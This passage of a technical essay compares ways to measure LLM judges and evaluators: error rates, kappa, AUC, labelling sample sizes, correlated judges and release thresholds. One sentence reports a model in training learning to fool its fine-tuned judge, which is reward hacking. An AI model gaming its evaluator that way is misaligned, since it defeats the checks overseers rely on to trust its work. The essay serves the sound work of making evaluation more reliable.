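Chance agreement is the accuracy the evaluator would have if it passed the same share of items at random. An evaluator that passes everything or rejects everything therefore has a kappa of zero. But kappa still depends on the base rate. When 20% of items are correct, kappa is 0.83 for STRICT and 0.63 for LENIENT, and when 80% are correct, the values swap. Someone who saw only the kappas would think one evaluator was better, when the difference comes from the share of items that are correct.

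J and balanced accuracy avoid this problem but don't show whether the errors are mostly false passes or false fails. They rank evaluators by the harm their errors do only when a false pass is r/(1 − r) times as harmful as a false fail, which is the ratio at which STRICT and LENIENT tie. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends these measures for choosing a judge to compare models. This works if the judge has the same error rates on every model, because the reported gap between models is then J times the true gap. But the judge with the highest J may not be the best one to approve code.

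The precision of a pass shows how far to trust accepted work, but not how much good work the evaluator rejected. An evaluator that passes one correct item out of 1,000 and fails the rest has a precision of 100%, however many of the others are correct. Researchers who train models disagree about whether to maximise precision or J, and Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved. Neither can be right for every use, since each gives the two errors a fixed relative weight, regardless of how much harm each error does in a particular use.

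For evaluators that give scores, papers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random wrong one. AUC covers all possible cutoffs, including many that nobody would use, so two evaluators can have the same AUC and very different error rates at the chosen cutoff. A very low AUC can still suggest that changing the cutoff won't help. RubricForge had an AUC of 0.485 and the general rubric 0.500, about what random scores would give, so a different cutoff would probably not have made either judge much more accurate.

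### A direct test of the intended use

An evaluator that scores well on these measures may not do well at its actual job. In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked judges for verdicts on 203 agent runs, about 23% of which had succeeded. They then used the same judges to choose one of ten runs at a task, picking at random from the runs the judge had passed. A run chosen without a judge succeeded 22.9% of the time.

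| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision of a pass | Success when choosing from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 47.8% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric | 46.3% | 53.2% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.3% | 58.6% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | 43.8% | 56.8% | 26.6% | 33.9% |
| Majority vote of three models | 42.9% | 57.6% | 26.9% | 31.3% |
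| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 56.0% | 25.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent, improved instructions | 58.6% | 63.4% | 32.4% | 45.5% |

Among the first six judges, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate but the worst at choosing. Gemini had the highest balanced accuracy and precision but ranked fifth at choosing. The rubric-based judge ranked first at choosing, although it had the second-lowest balanced accuracy and precision.

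The result for precision is surprising, because the precision of a pass limits how well this kind of selection can work. One likely explanation is that the published precision pools all the tasks. A judge can raise that figure by passing most runs of easy tasks and few runs of hard ones, but this does not help it choose among ten runs of the same task. With only 14 tasks, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

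The last judge scored best on every measure in the table. Han and colleagues had revised its instructions using its mistakes on other tasks, which reduced false passes from 105 to 71 but raised false fails from 9 to 13. A large enough improvement shows up in any measure, but when the candidates are close, a small trial of the intended use is more reliable than another summary statistic.

### Which items people need to label

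Checking only the work that passed, which is the work people will use, measures the precision of a pass but not the false-fail rate. Suppose STRICT judges 1,000 items, of which 200 are correct, and passes 180. People who label all 180 will find 16 wrong ones. They would find the same 16 whether the 820 rejected items included hundreds of correct ones or none.

To estimate the false-fail rate, people must also label some of the rejected items. A random 100 of them would contain about four correct ones. Scaling up to all 820 gives about 33 false fails and a false-fail rate of 17%, close to the true 18%. The estimate is rough, because four in 100 is compatible with a true share between 1.1% and 9.9%, which would put the false-fail rate between 5% and 33%. When most work fails, a small sample of fails is not enough, because each correct item in it represents many others.

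Confirming a low error rate takes many labels. If an evaluator has a false-pass rate of 1%, the probability that it passes none of 300 wrong items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no false passes in 300 wrong items therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the rate, with 95% confidence. Whenever no false passes are found, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of wrong items.

| Wrong items labelled, none of which passed | Upper limit on the false-pass rate | Random items to label if 20% are correct | Random items to label if 80% are correct |
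|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 | 150 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 125 | 500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 375 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,750 | 15,000 |

The precision of a false-pass estimate depends on the number of wrong items in the sample, not the sample's total size. Testing an evaluator of a very good system for false passes therefore takes many labels, since most of them go to correct work. Telling two low rates apart takes even more. An 80% chance of distinguishing a false-pass rate of 2% from one of 1% requires about 2,300 wrong items for each evaluator, while distinguishing 2% from 18% requires only about 50 each.

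Comparing two evaluators on the same items requires labels only for the items they disagree on, which can be far fewer than the full set. When both pass a wrong item, the mistake adds the same harm to both totals, so it doesn't affect which evaluator does less harm. Suppose STRICT and LENIENT are two cutoffs on one score, and of 1,000 items, LENIENT passes 160 that STRICT fails. If 128 of those are wrong and 32 are correct, LENIENT is better only if a false fail does more than four times as much harm as a false pass. In the RubricForge test, the two main judges disagreed on only three runs. However, labels on disagreements alone don't give either evaluator's error rates, so they can't show that both evaluators are bad.

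### Why the sample should come from the current system

An evaluator's error rates depend on whose work it judges, and the direction of its errors can change too. On the banking tasks, a grader called Archipelago rejected about 10% of the criteria that the agents had met. On the personal-productivity tasks, it rejected about half of them with the same underlying model. Testing it only on banking tasks would not have revealed this higher rate. Dücker and colleagues suggest that Archipelago, which reads a text snapshot of the agent's files, misses evidence of what the agent did in other programs, such as sending a message.

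An evaluator used in training has to be checked on new samples as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge of medical answers that gave models credit for criteria they had not met. Among the criteria that newly received credit during training, the credit was wrong for 39% at first and 65% later. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

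An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how well it will train a model. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse than before training. But xVerify, which was far more accurate than the Math-verify library, improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points more. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist-based judge that trained better models than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench, a test of such evaluators. In another case, a model in training learned to fool the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned.

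### Combining two evaluators

A developer can also use both evaluators, accepting only items that pass both or accepting items that pass at least one. If the errors of STRICT and LENIENT are independent, a wrong item passes both with probability 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. A correct item passes both with probability 0.82 × 0.98, or 80.36%, so the false-fail rate is 19.64%. Requiring only one pass swaps the false-pass and false-fail rates. The counts in the table are for 1,000 items, 20% of them correct.

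| Rule | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRICT alone | 2% | 18% | 16 | 36 |
| LENIENT alone | 18% | 2% | 144 | 4 |
| Both must pass the work | 0.36% | 19.64% | 2.9 | 39.3 |
| Either may pass the work | 19.64% | 0.36% | 157.1 | 0.7 |

Requiring items to pass LENIENT as well as STRICT removes 13 of the 16 false passes and adds only about three false fails. J alone would give no reason to combine the evaluators, because it is 0.80 for all four rules. The combination also takes little extra computation, since LENIENT needs to examine only the 180 items that STRICT passes. Using a second evaluator to review only the fails, as with TinyV, is a version of the rule that passes an item if either evaluator passes it.

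These gains depend on the errors being independent. If STRICT and LENIENT are two cutoffs on the same score, every item that passes STRICT also passes LENIENT. Requiring both passes then gives exactly STRICT's results, and accepting either gives LENIENT's. Partial overlap also reduces the gains. A correlation of 0.1 between their false passes would raise the combined false-pass rate from 0.36% to 0.90%. At 0.30, about the highest correlation these two error rates allow, the combined rate would be almost the same as STRICT's.

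LLM judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 items to nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is about

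*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

which gives 2.2 for this panel. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and instructions and also got about 2.6. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore prefer a model from a different family to the same model with new instructions. The panel of 21 still did better than any single judge, but combining correlated judges does not produce the very low error rates expected from independent ones.

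The best evaluator to pair with an LLM judge may be one that isn't an LLM, such as a test suite, because it probably misses different mistakes. The developer should still measure how often both accept the same wrong item. Multiplying their published false-pass rates is not a substitute, because an unusually subtle mistake can get past both.

### When tests cannot rule out danger

Some developers deliberately accept false fails when deciding how to release an AI model. Here a pass means that tests have ruled out a dangerous ability, so a false pass releases a dangerous model without enough protection, and a false fail puts unnecessary restrictions on a safe one. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having a High level of cybersecurity capability as a precaution, because its tests could not rule this out. The expected-cost formula can justify such a policy. If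 a false pass would do 99 times as much harm as a false fail, the developer should apply the restrictions whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. A few dozen reassuring test results can't show that the probability is that low. Restrictions can also keep defenders and researchers from useful tools, and better tests would reduce this harm without increasing the danger.

### What a comparison should report

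Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for evaluators used in training. Most of it applies to other uses as well, and a comparison of two evaluators needs a few additions:

- The intended use, with an estimate of what each error costs. If the costs are unknown, the report can give the cost ratio at which the better choice changes, such as 1.7 for the two versions of Gandalf.
- All four outcome counts for each evaluator on the same items, so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer, and a confidence interval for each error rate.
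- The base rate in the test and the base rate expected in use.
- Results for passing everything and for rejecting everything.
- The source of the items, including which model produced them, when, and how the researchers chose them for labelling.
- Who or what supplied the reference verdicts, and how often independent labellers agreed.
- The evaluator's exact version, instructions and cutoff, with the number of crashes and unreadable verdicts and how the researchers counted them. RubricForge, for example, counts an unreadable verdict as a fail.
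- Separate error rates for different kinds of task and styles of answer, and the results of a deliberate search for wrong work that passes.
- How often both evaluators make the same mistake, if anyone might combine them.
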